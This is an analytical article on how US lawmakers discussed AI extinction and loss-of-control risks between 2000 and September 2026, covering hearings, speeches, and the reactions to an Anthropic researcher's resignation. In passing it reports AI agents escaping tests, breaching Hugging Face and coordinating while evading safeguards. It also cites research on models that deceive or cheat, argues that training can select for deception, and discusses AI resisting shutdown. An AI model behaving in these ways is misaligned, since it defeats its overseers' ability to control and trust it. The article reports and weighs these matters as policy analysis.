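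Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was instead afraid of AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations "that are basically governments unto themselves", alongside the US government and foreign powers. He called this "the true nightmare". He questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for a stake of at least 10%. He asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of AI chips. He also cited average wages of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour for workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT.

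In May, Hawley had asked whether AI would turn out to be like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said he did not know, and went on to ask whether AI would serve the liberty of the American people or "the power of the few". Without that context, the atom bomb comparison could pass for a warning of mass death. Later in that hearing he listed possible harms and asked, "Did I miss anything?" The list was: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to free elections. It did not include extinction or loss of control, and he did not warn of either at the July hearing.

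Hawley's fear was close to Bernie Sanders's argument about wealth, while Blumenthal's was closer to Sanders's later argument about control. Press releases from Hawley's and Blumenthal's offices reflect this difference. Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and jobs moving overseas. Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* put his warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it" under the headline.

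Hawley and Blumenthal could still work together because they agreed on some remedies. In May, Hawley had doubted that a new agency would help, since companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and he preferred to let people sue. By July, Blumenthal wanted both an agency and a right to sue, with lawsuits as a check in case industry captured the agency. The two had already introduced one bill together. In their 2025 bill, which defines loss of control very broadly, Hawley eventually put his name to language about the danger he had left off his list.

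Members' support for a pause did not match their fear of losing control of AI. In May, Hawley pressed all three witnesses on an open letter that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked whether a pause wouldn't help people develop safety standards. Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but preferred safety tests to a pause of fixed length. Marcus had signed the letter, but mainly to draw attention to the problem. Blumenthal opposed a pause because adversaries would continue development, and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." In July, Blumenthal was openly worried about machines that resist being turned off, but he again said he did not think a pause would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcers.

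### The House committee on China, June 2025

Superintelligence came up on June 25, 2025, at a hearing on competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The official transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). The chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, said the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its center. The senior Democrat, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, began with a stroke survivor who can speak again thanks to AI. He then described a Chinese robot dog that fired a machine gun and a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents.

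Krishnamoorthi then played a clip from the film *The Matrix*. He said it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", and that this army was a form of AGI. He then said China was doing everything it could to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He called "the nightmare scenario" a wake-up call for Congress.

It isn't clear which nightmare Krishnamoorthi meant. In the film, the machines rule over everyone, Chinese or American. If China dominated AGI and used it for surveillance, the machines would be obeying the Chinese Communist Party, which is misuse. His sentence about China is also ambiguous, since either China or AGI could be doing the surveilling. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quoted that sentence and said members of both parties at the hearing were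 adamant that the United States must lead. Krishnamoorthi had also said earlier that the country would face "extreme risks" if the Chinese Communist Party dominated AI, a broader use of the phrase than in the 2024 Senate framework.

His next remarks make it more likely that he also feared loss of control. He cited a report that a leading OpenAI scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI, and he said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". That rule would hold back American companies as well as Chinese ones, so he was probably not concerned only with who owned the technology.

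Krishnamoorthi was also working on the AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values. In his remarks, he himself warned of loss of control, but he warned about China at greater length.

The witnesses disagreed about how much to worry. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense think tank, said the United States could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and the country slows down enough for China to overtake it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that there were two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one toward superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems. He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization, and suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed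 close.

Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, took up the second race. She asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of its AI and so create "an independent AGI or ASI actor" that the whole world would have to deal with (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In her scenario neither country wins, which departed from the premise of the hearing. She was clearly asking about loss of control, but she asked whether it was possible and didn't say there that she expected it. Her question is stronger evidence of concern than Blumenthal's use of Altman's line in 2023, because she kept to the danger and included her own country.

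Nathaniel Moran asked about strategic surprise from automated research and development, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing. The idea is that once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up so much that a country gains a decisive lead before its rivals notice. This could also leave people less time to check whether they can control each new system, but a question about strategic surprise is mainly about being overtaken, so it does not amount to a warning of loss of control.

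The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the commentary, called the 2025 hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That is debatable, because at the Senate hearing of July 2023 three leading figures in AI testified about loss of control, and the chairman described a superhuman system making a virus on its own. But it was new for members to raise the subject at a hearing about beating China, where they could easily have left it out.

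### Crane's question, April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The members' words come from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report that Newsday carried and Min, a participant, posted on his website. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, acknowledged that AI was not going away, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

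Crane asked about the fear without attributing it to anyone or saying that he shared it. He probably took it seriously, because he could have asked the experts about almost anything. "Our own destruction" suggests extinction but could also mean the ruin of the country, and he did not say whether the cause would be a machine disobeying people or a person misusing one. The news report's headline, which refers to fears of "destruction", makes his question sound more like a claim.

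In the report, only Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, directly answered whether AI will destroy humanity. He said "I don't think it's going to kill us" but urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because "We need to know a lot more about how the models work." Beall, who was also on the panel, had told the China committee ten months earlier that people might lose control of advanced AI. This time, the report says, he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns. The two men had different priorities, but their remarks don't show that the panel split over whether AI will destroy humanity.

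Other members used almost as dramatic language about different dangers. Min, a California Democrat, warned of popular unrest. He said that people would soon start to feel AI's effects and that if Congress did not prepare, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". This was his own warning of disaster, but he did not say what would cause it. Several members also worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected customers because it could apparently hack banks and government agencies.

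Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, came closest to describing an AI system that disobeys. He was concerned that a system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own conclusion about what was moral. This would count as loss of control under Hawley and Blumenthal's broad definition if the system acted against its instructions. McGuire's concern was unusual because most people who warn of loss of control fear that AI will have too little regard for human life, not too much.

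## What members said in speeches and interviews

Members talk more freely in speeches and interviews than in committee hearings, where each has only a few minutes. They can digress, joke or admit that they don't know something. The settings range from a commencement address to a podcast with a sympathetic host. The public often sees or hears only excerpts, because reporters cut interviews and other people shorten them again when they quote them.

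Don Beyer discussed existential risk in an early 2024 interview, FedScoop's *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*. He began his answer with "I don't know" and said he was trying to learn how real the danger was, because it would be irresponsible not to. He also complained that many in the industry dismiss the risk, and said he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". This part circulates online without the rest of his answer, and by itself it sounds as if he had made up his mind.

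### Brad Sherman's successor species

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned about superhuman machines 22 years before ChatGPT came out. He raised the topic on May 17, 2000, near the end of a House speech that also covered trade with China. His staff had told him he would "look weird", according to the Congressional Record (2000). He ranked "engineered intelligence" with nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation among the threats to humankind. He said computer engineers might someday invent machines that "may or may not regard us as their appropriate peers or masters", and genetic engineers might produce an animal more intelligent than any person. He wanted a national commission to consider the issue. He was speaking for himself when he warned of loss of control, but the warning was tentative, and he conceded that the subject was still science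 fiction.

Sherman is now known for a comparison to the Neanderthals, which he did not make that evening. It appears in *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), a keynote address to a healthcare technology conference. The address describes the last time a higher intelligence arose on Earth, roughly 50,000 years ago, when our own ancestors said hello to the Neanderthals: "It did not work out so well for the Neanderthals." The text on Sherman's website is a version he updated in October 2013, so it doesn't prove that he used the line in 2007. He had used it by June 19, 2008, when he included it in his prepared statement for a hearing on genetic engineering, reproduced in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008). He submitted a version of the keynote to the House Science Committee in 2019, as *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2019),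 and was still using the comparison in 2026.

Sherman says in the sentence before the Neanderthal passage that genetic engineers and computer engineers are both working toward new levels of intelligence. People who quote the passage as a warning about AI usually leave that sentence out. Sherman expected the engineers to create "new species" and thought either group might do so first.

His argument about computers has changed little since the keynote:

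1. Computers will surpass human intelligence, partly because engineers will use each generation of machines to design the next.
2. Intelligence is the most powerful thing on Earth, so whoever has the most of it dominates.
3. Keeping the computer in a box won't protect anyone, because some people would give it the means to act on the world in return for "a good stock tip".
4. A superior machine that wanted to survive and expand could therefore do to us what our ancestors did to the Neanderthals.
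5. But a machine can be intelligent without wanting anything. Sherman calls the missing ingredient "ambition". His washing machine doesn't seem to care whether he turns it off, and his pet mouse does.

Sherman concludes that engineers should make computers as useful as possible while keeping ambition out of them. In *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023), a House speech on April 28, 2023, he proposed spending 10 percent of all AI research money on monitoring for self-awareness, volition and ambition, and on preventing them. He added that researchers might need to check whether the AI knew they were watching. By 2026 he had introduced a bill to fund research on such a monitor, which he was describing as a "small box on top of the big box".

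The Neanderthal comparison is the weakest part of the argument. In *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans*, Bowkett (2026) reported on an Indiana University study that found Neanderthals' intelligence comparable to ours. Researchers quoted by IFLScience cited cave paintings, ritual structures and ornaments as signs of abstract thought, and doubted that cognitive limitations caused the Neanderthals' extinction. If they are right, Neanderthals are not an example of a more intelligent species replacing a less intelligent one. Their disappearance from Europe within a few thousand years of meeting a rival about as intelligent as they were is still worrying, but it does not support Sherman's second step. The two kinds of human also needed the same land and food, while computers don't need food. Chimpanzees would be a better example for Sherman, because they survive largely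 where people allow them to.

Sherman himself raised an objection to the fifth step of his warning. In 2023 he said that if you told the largest computer you planned to unplug it and sell it for parts, it would help you work out the price. He made the same point in his UCLA commencement address on June 14, 2026, which his office published as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). He said the most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them", so "we may luck out" even without controls.

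That is probably too hopeful, because a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. A capable AI agent might work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing the task its developers gave it, and resist for that reason. Five weeks after the address, OpenAI disclosed that its agent had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, which can be explained without assuming that the agent was self-aware. Sherman's own office sounded more worried than he did. Its page on his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, cites research in the journal Nature on models that can deceive, cheat and even plot murder "in furtherance of a single goal". A monitor that looked only for self-awareness could miss all of that, but Sherman's version would also look for "self-direction", which is broad enough to include it.

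Sherman's estimate of when AI will become dangerous has changed more than his concern about it. At a UCLA commencement in 2005, he said computer engineers were "roughly three decades away" from a self-aware machine far more intelligent than people, which would put it around 2035. In April 2023, as other members grew nervous about ChatGPT, he moved his estimate to the second half of the century. Two MIT professors had told House members that such systems were like a parrot, which can say the right thing without understanding it, and Sherman concluded that AI would probably not be truly intelligent for decades. At UCLA in 2026, he quoted his 2005 forecast and joked that he was "obviously" a prophet, but did not mention his 2023 forecast.

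Sherman has nevertheless clearly warned, in his own words, of both extinction and loss of control. In the 2026 address he said that his "highest concern" about AI was the existential threat it poses, and that the graduates' generation might be the first to decide whether the species survives. He spent nearly as much time on genetic engineering, which he considered the surer danger in one respect because DNA comes with a will to survive. He said that even the tiniest insect minds being taken apart, while the best computers don't seem to.

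### Bill Foster and deceptive algorithms

Sherman finds it reassuring that computers, unlike insects, did not evolve, but Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, thinks they do evolve in the relevant sense. Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. He has said that he became "much more worried" over five years because of an analogy between the evolution of AI algorithms and that of living organisms, many of whose strategies are deceptive.

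That remark probably comes from an interview with FedScoop, which Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker* summarizes. According to the summary, Foster said AI algorithms are engaged in a survival of the fittest that forces some of them to adopt deceptive practices. He saw early signs of what "looks like deceptive behavior" in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He also asked how lawmakers would resist private companies' influence on AI regulation.

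Foster argues that algorithms can come to deceive people without any bad intentions, much as a harmless fly can evolve to look like a wasp. Birds left the fly's wasp-like ancestors alone, so they lived long enough to breed. Similarly, people keep the algorithms that do well and discard the others, so if deception helps an algorithm do well, deception will spread. Foster leaves listeners to infer that people can't reliably control a system that deceives them.

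An article in TIME lists three conditions for natural selection, which it credits to the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fittest variants spread more successfully. AI meets all three, at least loosely, because developers train many versions of a model, build new models on older ones, and make more copies of the ones that score well and sell.

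People do the selecting in AI development, so it resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders have made animals tamer. A 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences accepts this but denies that the same holds for AI. According to a summary by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, the paper argues that selecting for intelligence makes AI systems both better at deceiving people and more likely to do it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry disputes the paper and answers the title question with "nothing much". He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had earlier made a more optimistic case about AI evolution.

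This disagreement depends on whether developers can tell what they are selecting for. A dog breeder can see whether a puppy bites, but a developer who rewards a model for correct answers may also be rewarding answers that only look correct. If graders can't tell the difference, training favors answers that look correct, whether or not they are. The analogy is therefore a good reason to expect some deceptive behavior from AI, but a weaker reason to expect the drive to survive and multiply that worries Sherman, because developers who noticed such a drive would have strong reason to select against it.

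In these remarks, Foster himself warns about deception, which is one route to loss of control, but not about extinction. The host of the podcast For Humanity titled an episode with him *The Congressman Who Gets AI Extinction Risk*, which goes further than Foster's remarks.

### Don Beyer's one chance in a thousand

Beyer's argument doesn't depend on whether Foster is right about evolution. Beyer has said that as long as "really thoughtful people" such as Geoffrey Hinton worry about the end of humanity, Congress can't ignore the danger. Even if the chance is only one in a thousand, he added, "one in a 1000 happens". On this reasoning, outsiders can't treat the probability as zero when serious experts are worried, and even a small probability deserves the government's attention because the loss would be total.

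The arithmetic supports him, because one thousandth of the world's population is about eight million people, nearly as many as live in Virginia, and no government would ignore a threat that was certain to kill that many. He did not specify whether he meant one in a thousand altogether or each year. A yearly risk of that size would add up to almost 10 percent over a century.

Beyer offered the number as an "even if", not as an estimate, so critics could object that it is invented. The same reasoning could also make Congress drop everything for any disaster a clever person can imagine. But Beyer relies on the concerns of experts. Hinton helped invent the technology, and other leading researchers share his concern. The argument is still only as good as the experts' judgment, and experts disagree. In the FedScoop interview, Beyer answered sceptics by saying that many people also don't take climate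 change seriously, or the 1,600 nuclear weapons that the United States has aimed at other people "or vice versa". These examples show that people can ignore a real danger, but they don't show that the danger from AI is real.

Beyer's argument from a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies paying attention, and perhaps spending money on research, but it can't by itself justify a ban. He also expects AI to help most people live to 100 and to speed up fusion power, and delaying AI would delay those benefits.

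At a business summit in the French embassy in late 2024, Beyer compared a rogue superintelligence to Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, and said, "We have to treat it as real." ARLnow's *Bias, deepfakes and “Skynet”-style risks are among Beyer’s AI priorities* also quotes him saying that he sometimes felt his small role on the House's 24-member AI task force was "making sure we don't forget about the existential risks". In the same speech, he said that none of the 14 bills the task force hoped to pass was specifically regulatory. He placed more hope in a new Geneva Convention on AI that every country would join.

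By about May 2026, when he appeared on the podcast Practical AI, he had a clearer idea of how things might go wrong. "I don't want it to be real," he said of existential risk, but he said nearly everyone he met was concerned about it. He thought superintelligence might grow out of existing systems without anyone planning it, just as the human brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years without a designer. He also raised what researchers call the alignment problem, asking, "How do we know it's gonna want what we want?"

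The published transcript is garbled in the middle of this argument. It quotes Beyer as saying of AI that "we know it's going to design artificial superintelligence". He had just explained that no one designed the brain, so he almost certainly said that no one is going to design superintelligence either. The transcript also misnames Anthropic's chief executive as "Dario Amadeus".

Beyer also mixed up existential risk with consciousness. When discussing the risk, he recommended a book on how consciousness evolved and mentioned that the biologist Richard Dawkins believes Claude, Anthropic's AI, is already conscious. The podcast's host, Chris Benson, pointed out that intelligence can arise without consciousness. Misalignment can too, and a system that pursues the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. People could solve the alignment problem without learning where consciousness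 comes from.

On the podcast he was doubtful about halting development. He recalled a short statement against superintelligence from late 2025. He credited it to a group that Pope Leo had gathered, but the conditions he described match those in the Future of Life Institute's statement. He said it was "nice to have the statement" but did not see how to make it "actionable", which makes it still less likely that he had signed it.

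Beyer returned to university in 2022, aiming for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, according to Nover's *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he enrolled when questions about regulating AI came up, and that he reads books about geometry for fun. In early 2024 he told FedScoop that he was taking object-oriented programming, a way of organizing code, and that his Thursday morning lab clashed with hearings. Practical AI's host wrongly introduced him as a PhD student in 2026. That January he was still completing the coursework required before the master's program, according to George Mason University's *The Future of Fusion Energy and AI With Hon. Don Beyer* (2026).

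His studies are good evidence that he takes the subject seriously, but they add little to his argument. Introductory programming courses don't cover how likely extinction is, and he relies on Hinton's judgment for that. He warns in his own voice of an existential risk with a low or unknown probability. In 2026 he added loss of control as the cause.

Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, relies even more heavily on experts. She has said that experts who helped create the technology call it "an existential threat to humanity", and added, "We might want to listen." The first remark relays other people's warning. In the second, she doesn't say outright that she believes them, but people usually say "we might want to listen" when they think that not listening would be foolish. Her statement therefore narrowly counts as a first-person warning of extinction. She gives no cause,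 so it is not a warning of loss of control.

### Romney, Rounds, Hawley and Murphy

Sherman, Foster, Beyer and Wasserman Schultz are all House Democrats. Among Republicans, Mitt Romney came closest to their position. He spoke to Roll Call in 2024 about "existential" consequences. He had just proposed his framework on extreme risks, so he probably meant people using AI to build or launch a weapon, not a system escaping control. He also said, when discussing the proposal's prospects that year, that Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

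Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI forums, has warned that "bad guys can use artificial intelligence to create new pandemics" and could alter genes in ways that would be extremely hard to defend against. This is his own serious warning of misuse. A bad enough pandemic could threaten the human species, but Rounds did not say that, and in his scenario the AI follows human instructions. Richard Blumenthal also worried about viruses, but he imagined a system making one by itself. Based on these remarks, Rounds does not belong on a list of members who have warned of extinction or loss of control.

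In a 2025 speech against transhumanism, Josh Hawley said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, for instance by merging with machines. Hawley was saying that two sets of values are incompatible, and he wanted to protect a national creed. The remark fits his earlier fear of AI in the hands of a few corporations. It can sound like a warning of extinction or loss of control when quoted beside Sherman's talk of a successor species, but a country could lose its creed even if its people survived and kept control of their computers. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal, which defines loss of control broadly, is better evidence that he takes that danger seriously.

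Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, used stronger language about a different danger. He said he worried that American democracy and many others "could frankly collapse" under "the economic and the spiritual impacts of advanced AI". A permanent, worldwide collapse of democracy might count as an existential risk in the broad sense, but Murphy did not predict that. He named economic and spiritual causes, not a system that escapes its developers, so his warning belongs under "something else".

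Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, expressed more regret than any other member. He said that the more he learned about AI, the more he thought that "maybe humankind would've been better off if we didn't discover this", then immediately added that the cat was out of the bag and that AI was now a race. He did not say what he feared, so any specific danger would be a guess, but the strength of his regret suggests he was worried about more than job losses.

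Some members talk about very advanced AI without expressing any such doubt. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has compared competition with China over AI to the race to the moon. He said the finish line was less clear this time but might be AGI, which he described as "human-level or greater machine cognition". He treats the kind of machine that worries Sherman and Beyer as the goal of the race. His comparison rests on the assumption that whoever builds AGI first will be able to control it, as the Americans could control their own spacecraft. At UCLA, Sherman asked the graduates to think less about how to beat China and more about how to work with all nations to keep intelligence "a human monopoly".

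## Responses to the Anthropic researchers' warnings of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, dozens of members responded to the same few posts on X within days of each other. Their responses are easier to compare than Brad Sherman's House speech of 2000 and Don Beyer's podcast interview of 2026, for example. Members usually choose when to talk about AI, so when two of them sound different, it is hard to know whether they disagree or were answering different questions.

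On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that he had spent three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that his post drew more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as ">10% within the next decade".

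Coxon described what AI developers believe could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability for a period ending around 2036. A member of Congress could accept that the developers are frightened and still think they are wrong. In these statements, neither specified a cause, though Courtney Rozen of Reuters wrote that Coxon was concerned about AI escaping human control.

Some members who spoke that week may have been responding to OpenAI or to the Hugging Face breach as much as to Coxon. On September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Members had also had seven weeks to think about the breach.

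### What members asked for

Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. The table lists eight members whose responses Rozen and Solender reported. The last column gives the danger each member named in the quoted remarks.

| Member | Party, state and chamber | Response | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Kelly | Democrat, Arizona, Senate | Washington should "wake up and take this seriously" | None |
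| Johnny Olszewski | Democrat, Maryland, House | Congress should act "with urgency" | None |
| Anna Paulina Luna | Republican, Florida, House | A "special session on AI" | None |
| Ted Cruz | Republican, Texas, Senate | A bill he was negotiating | "Catastrophic risks" |
| Ruben Gallego | Democrat, Arizona, Senate | A bipartisan select committee on AI | None |
| Nathaniel Moran | Republican, Texas, House | "Deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" | None |
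| Joe Morelle | Democrat, New York, House | A top priority for the next Congress | None |
| Greg Landsman | Democrat, Ohio, House | Regulation, which he called "so straightforward" | None |

Two researchers had just said that AI could kill everyone, but none of these eight members was quoted repeating the claim. Reporters quoted only a sentence or two from each, so some may have gone further in unpublished remarks. However, a reporter would be unlikely to leave out a senator's prediction of extinction.

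A response like Kelly's commits a member to little. His "this" could refer to extinction, the breach or the risks of AI in general, whereas Debbie Wasserman Schultz named an existential threat. Kelly and Olszewski both expressed concern in their own words, but neither warned of anything in particular.

On the television program *The View*, Cruz spoke of "catastrophic" risks, a term that covers both misuse and loss of control. He said he was working on a bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar. Thune had already told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026).

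LaCasse notes that people close to the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. But Thune said in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so the resignation can't have given the senators the idea, though it may have made them hurry.

Nathaniel Moran's response seems the most restrained of the eight, although he had been the cosponsor of Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act since July, which is more than most of the members who demanded urgency had done. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" but also that Congress "cannot ignore the realities of AI". Solender presents him as an example of a more cautious approach to legislation.

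Morelle and Landsman, both Democrats, mostly criticized Republicans. Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing the last four years". Landsman complained that even the industry wanted regulation but House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, didn't care. Landsman also thought regulating AI would be easier than fixing the national debt. That may be true, but by September 11 the senators working on the bipartisan bill disagreed about how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

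On September 9, Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach and asked for answers by October 1. His Senate subcommittee on disaster management was planning an investigation. He may well have already been preparing the letter when Coxon's post appeared, because he sent it only a day later and other members had been writing to OpenAI for weeks. Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI, asking about reports that its agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate with each other while evading safeguards.

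These letters are about loss of control, and they are much more specific than anything in the table. Hawley's is the more surprising, since he had not warned of that danger at the 2023 hearings. In his letter, he wrote of "other incidents of AI models going rogue". He was also still concerned about corporate power, and called OpenAI's conduct of the test "reckless".

On September 11, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter asking Johnson to recall the House "immediately" and keep it in session until Congress advanced safeguards against "catastrophic risk posed by advanced artificial intelligence". *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists three Democrats as early cosigners, Lieu, George Whitesides of California and Lori Trahan. Liccardo imagined children reading a "post-apocalyptic history", probably written by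 an AI, titled "Why Congress Slept". The title is a play on *Why England Slept*, John F. Kennedy's book about Britain before the Second World War.

Liccardo is warning of catastrophe in his own voice, but not quite of extinction, because his scenario still has children to read the book. An AI that writes history after an apocalypse suggests loss of control, but he was joking, so we shouldn't infer much from it.

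### Who was new to the subject

According to Rozen, the reaction was broader than the reactions to earlier warnings by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it included members "who do not often forcefully engage" in debates on governing AI. She does not name them. Lieu, Bernie Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal and Chris Murphy, who also called for new rules that week, had all warned about AI before, though not all about the same danger. Nathaniel Moran was engaged in the debate through his bill, and Cruz through his negotiations.

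That leaves Kelly, Luna, Gallego, Olszewski, Morelle, Landsman and Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, as the members most likely to be speaking about the gravest AI risks for the first time. Murray is the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates money to federal agencies, so her interest could matter if Congress ever funds AI safety work on a large scale. These members may not be new to AI policy, though, and any of them could easily have raised the gravest risks before at a town hall that no reporter covered.

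### Members and officials who were not alarmed

One Democrat, the ranking member (senior minority member) of a House committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The member, who spoke to Solender on condition of anonymity, said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but that Congress did need "a better handle" on AI.

The same member supported a select committee, a panel that a chamber sets up for a single subject. The member's reason was that it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn a great deal about AI when a select committee could do that work for them. Support for Gallego's proposal is therefore poor evidence that a member fears AI, because someone who thought the warning was false could support it just as readily.

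The number of other members who privately agreed with the ranking member is unknown, but it was probably larger than the public statements suggest. A frightening post had spread widely online and an election was coming, so a member who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain by saying so, and the one who did say so wanted to stay anonymous.

House leaders mostly kept silent. Johnson planned a vote for the following week on a bill to stop data centers from raising people's energy costs, but gave no sign that the House would vote on regulating AI before the election. His spokesperson did not comment on Liccardo's letter. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create a select committee if his party won the majority.

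President Donald Trump said on September 10 that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Tuoi Tre News reports that he worried instead about being "put in a very bad position" if the United States did not win in AI, though he thought it was well ahead of China. His view probably makes it politically riskier for Republicans in Congress to warn about extinction.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as a fear of data centers and of change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). He thought competition and cooperation between companies and the government could deal with the risks. Michael was not neutral about Anthropic, though that does not make him wrong about extinction. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and he said that about 90 percent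 of the department's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers.

### The Trahan and Beyer letter

On September 16, Trahan and Beyer sent House leaders a letter signed by seven Democrats and three Republicans. The Democrats were Trahan, Beyer, Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Valerie Foushee, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island and Veronica Escobar of Texas. The Republicans were Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

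Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for the House to take up legislation immediately to strengthen the oversight, security and transparency of AI. According to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), they pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already sent to the full House, and others that were ready for committees to consider. They described the recent incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" and were especially concerned about critical infrastructure and the financial system.

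The passages of the letter that Trahan's office published do not mention extinction or use the term "loss of control". The signers were plainly worried about loss of control in the broad sense, since the incidents involved AI agents that broke out of tests. But they described its effects on "economic and national security", as they might have described an attack by foreign hackers. The word "existential" appears only in the office's introduction, which attributes the concern to researchers and company leaders. By signing, the members warned of serious incidents to come and at most relayed other people's warnings of extinction.

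Lieu and Trahan had both signed Liccardo's letter, which mentioned a post-apocalyptic history book, five days before this calmer joint letter. The difference in tone probably reflects the need for a joint letter to be acceptable to its least worried signer, rather than a change in their views. This one had to be acceptable to three Republicans, and to people who disagreed about legislation. In June, Lieu and Foushee had rejected a draft AI bill by Obernolte and Trahan, but in September all four could sign a request to advance "these bills" without agreeing on which ones. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* (2026) took its title from Beyer, who could speak more dramatically outside the letter than in it.

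The Republican signatures are nevertheless better evidence of concern than most of the posts on X. Luna called for a special session the day before Trump said he was not worried. Obernolte, Franklin and Fitzpatrick signed six days after his statement. They told their own leaders that doing nothing was a mistake, though they did not contradict Trump about extinction.

### Conviction, the election and the rest of September

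Coxon posted eight weeks before the November 3 midterm election, with every House seat on the ballot. Members could look responsible by calling for action without political risk, because there was hardly time for a vote that might anger anyone. Bill Foster, who supported a select committee, said in a statement quoted by LaCasse that AI was "consistently one of the top issues" among voters at home. Morelle and Landsman were in effect already campaigning on it.

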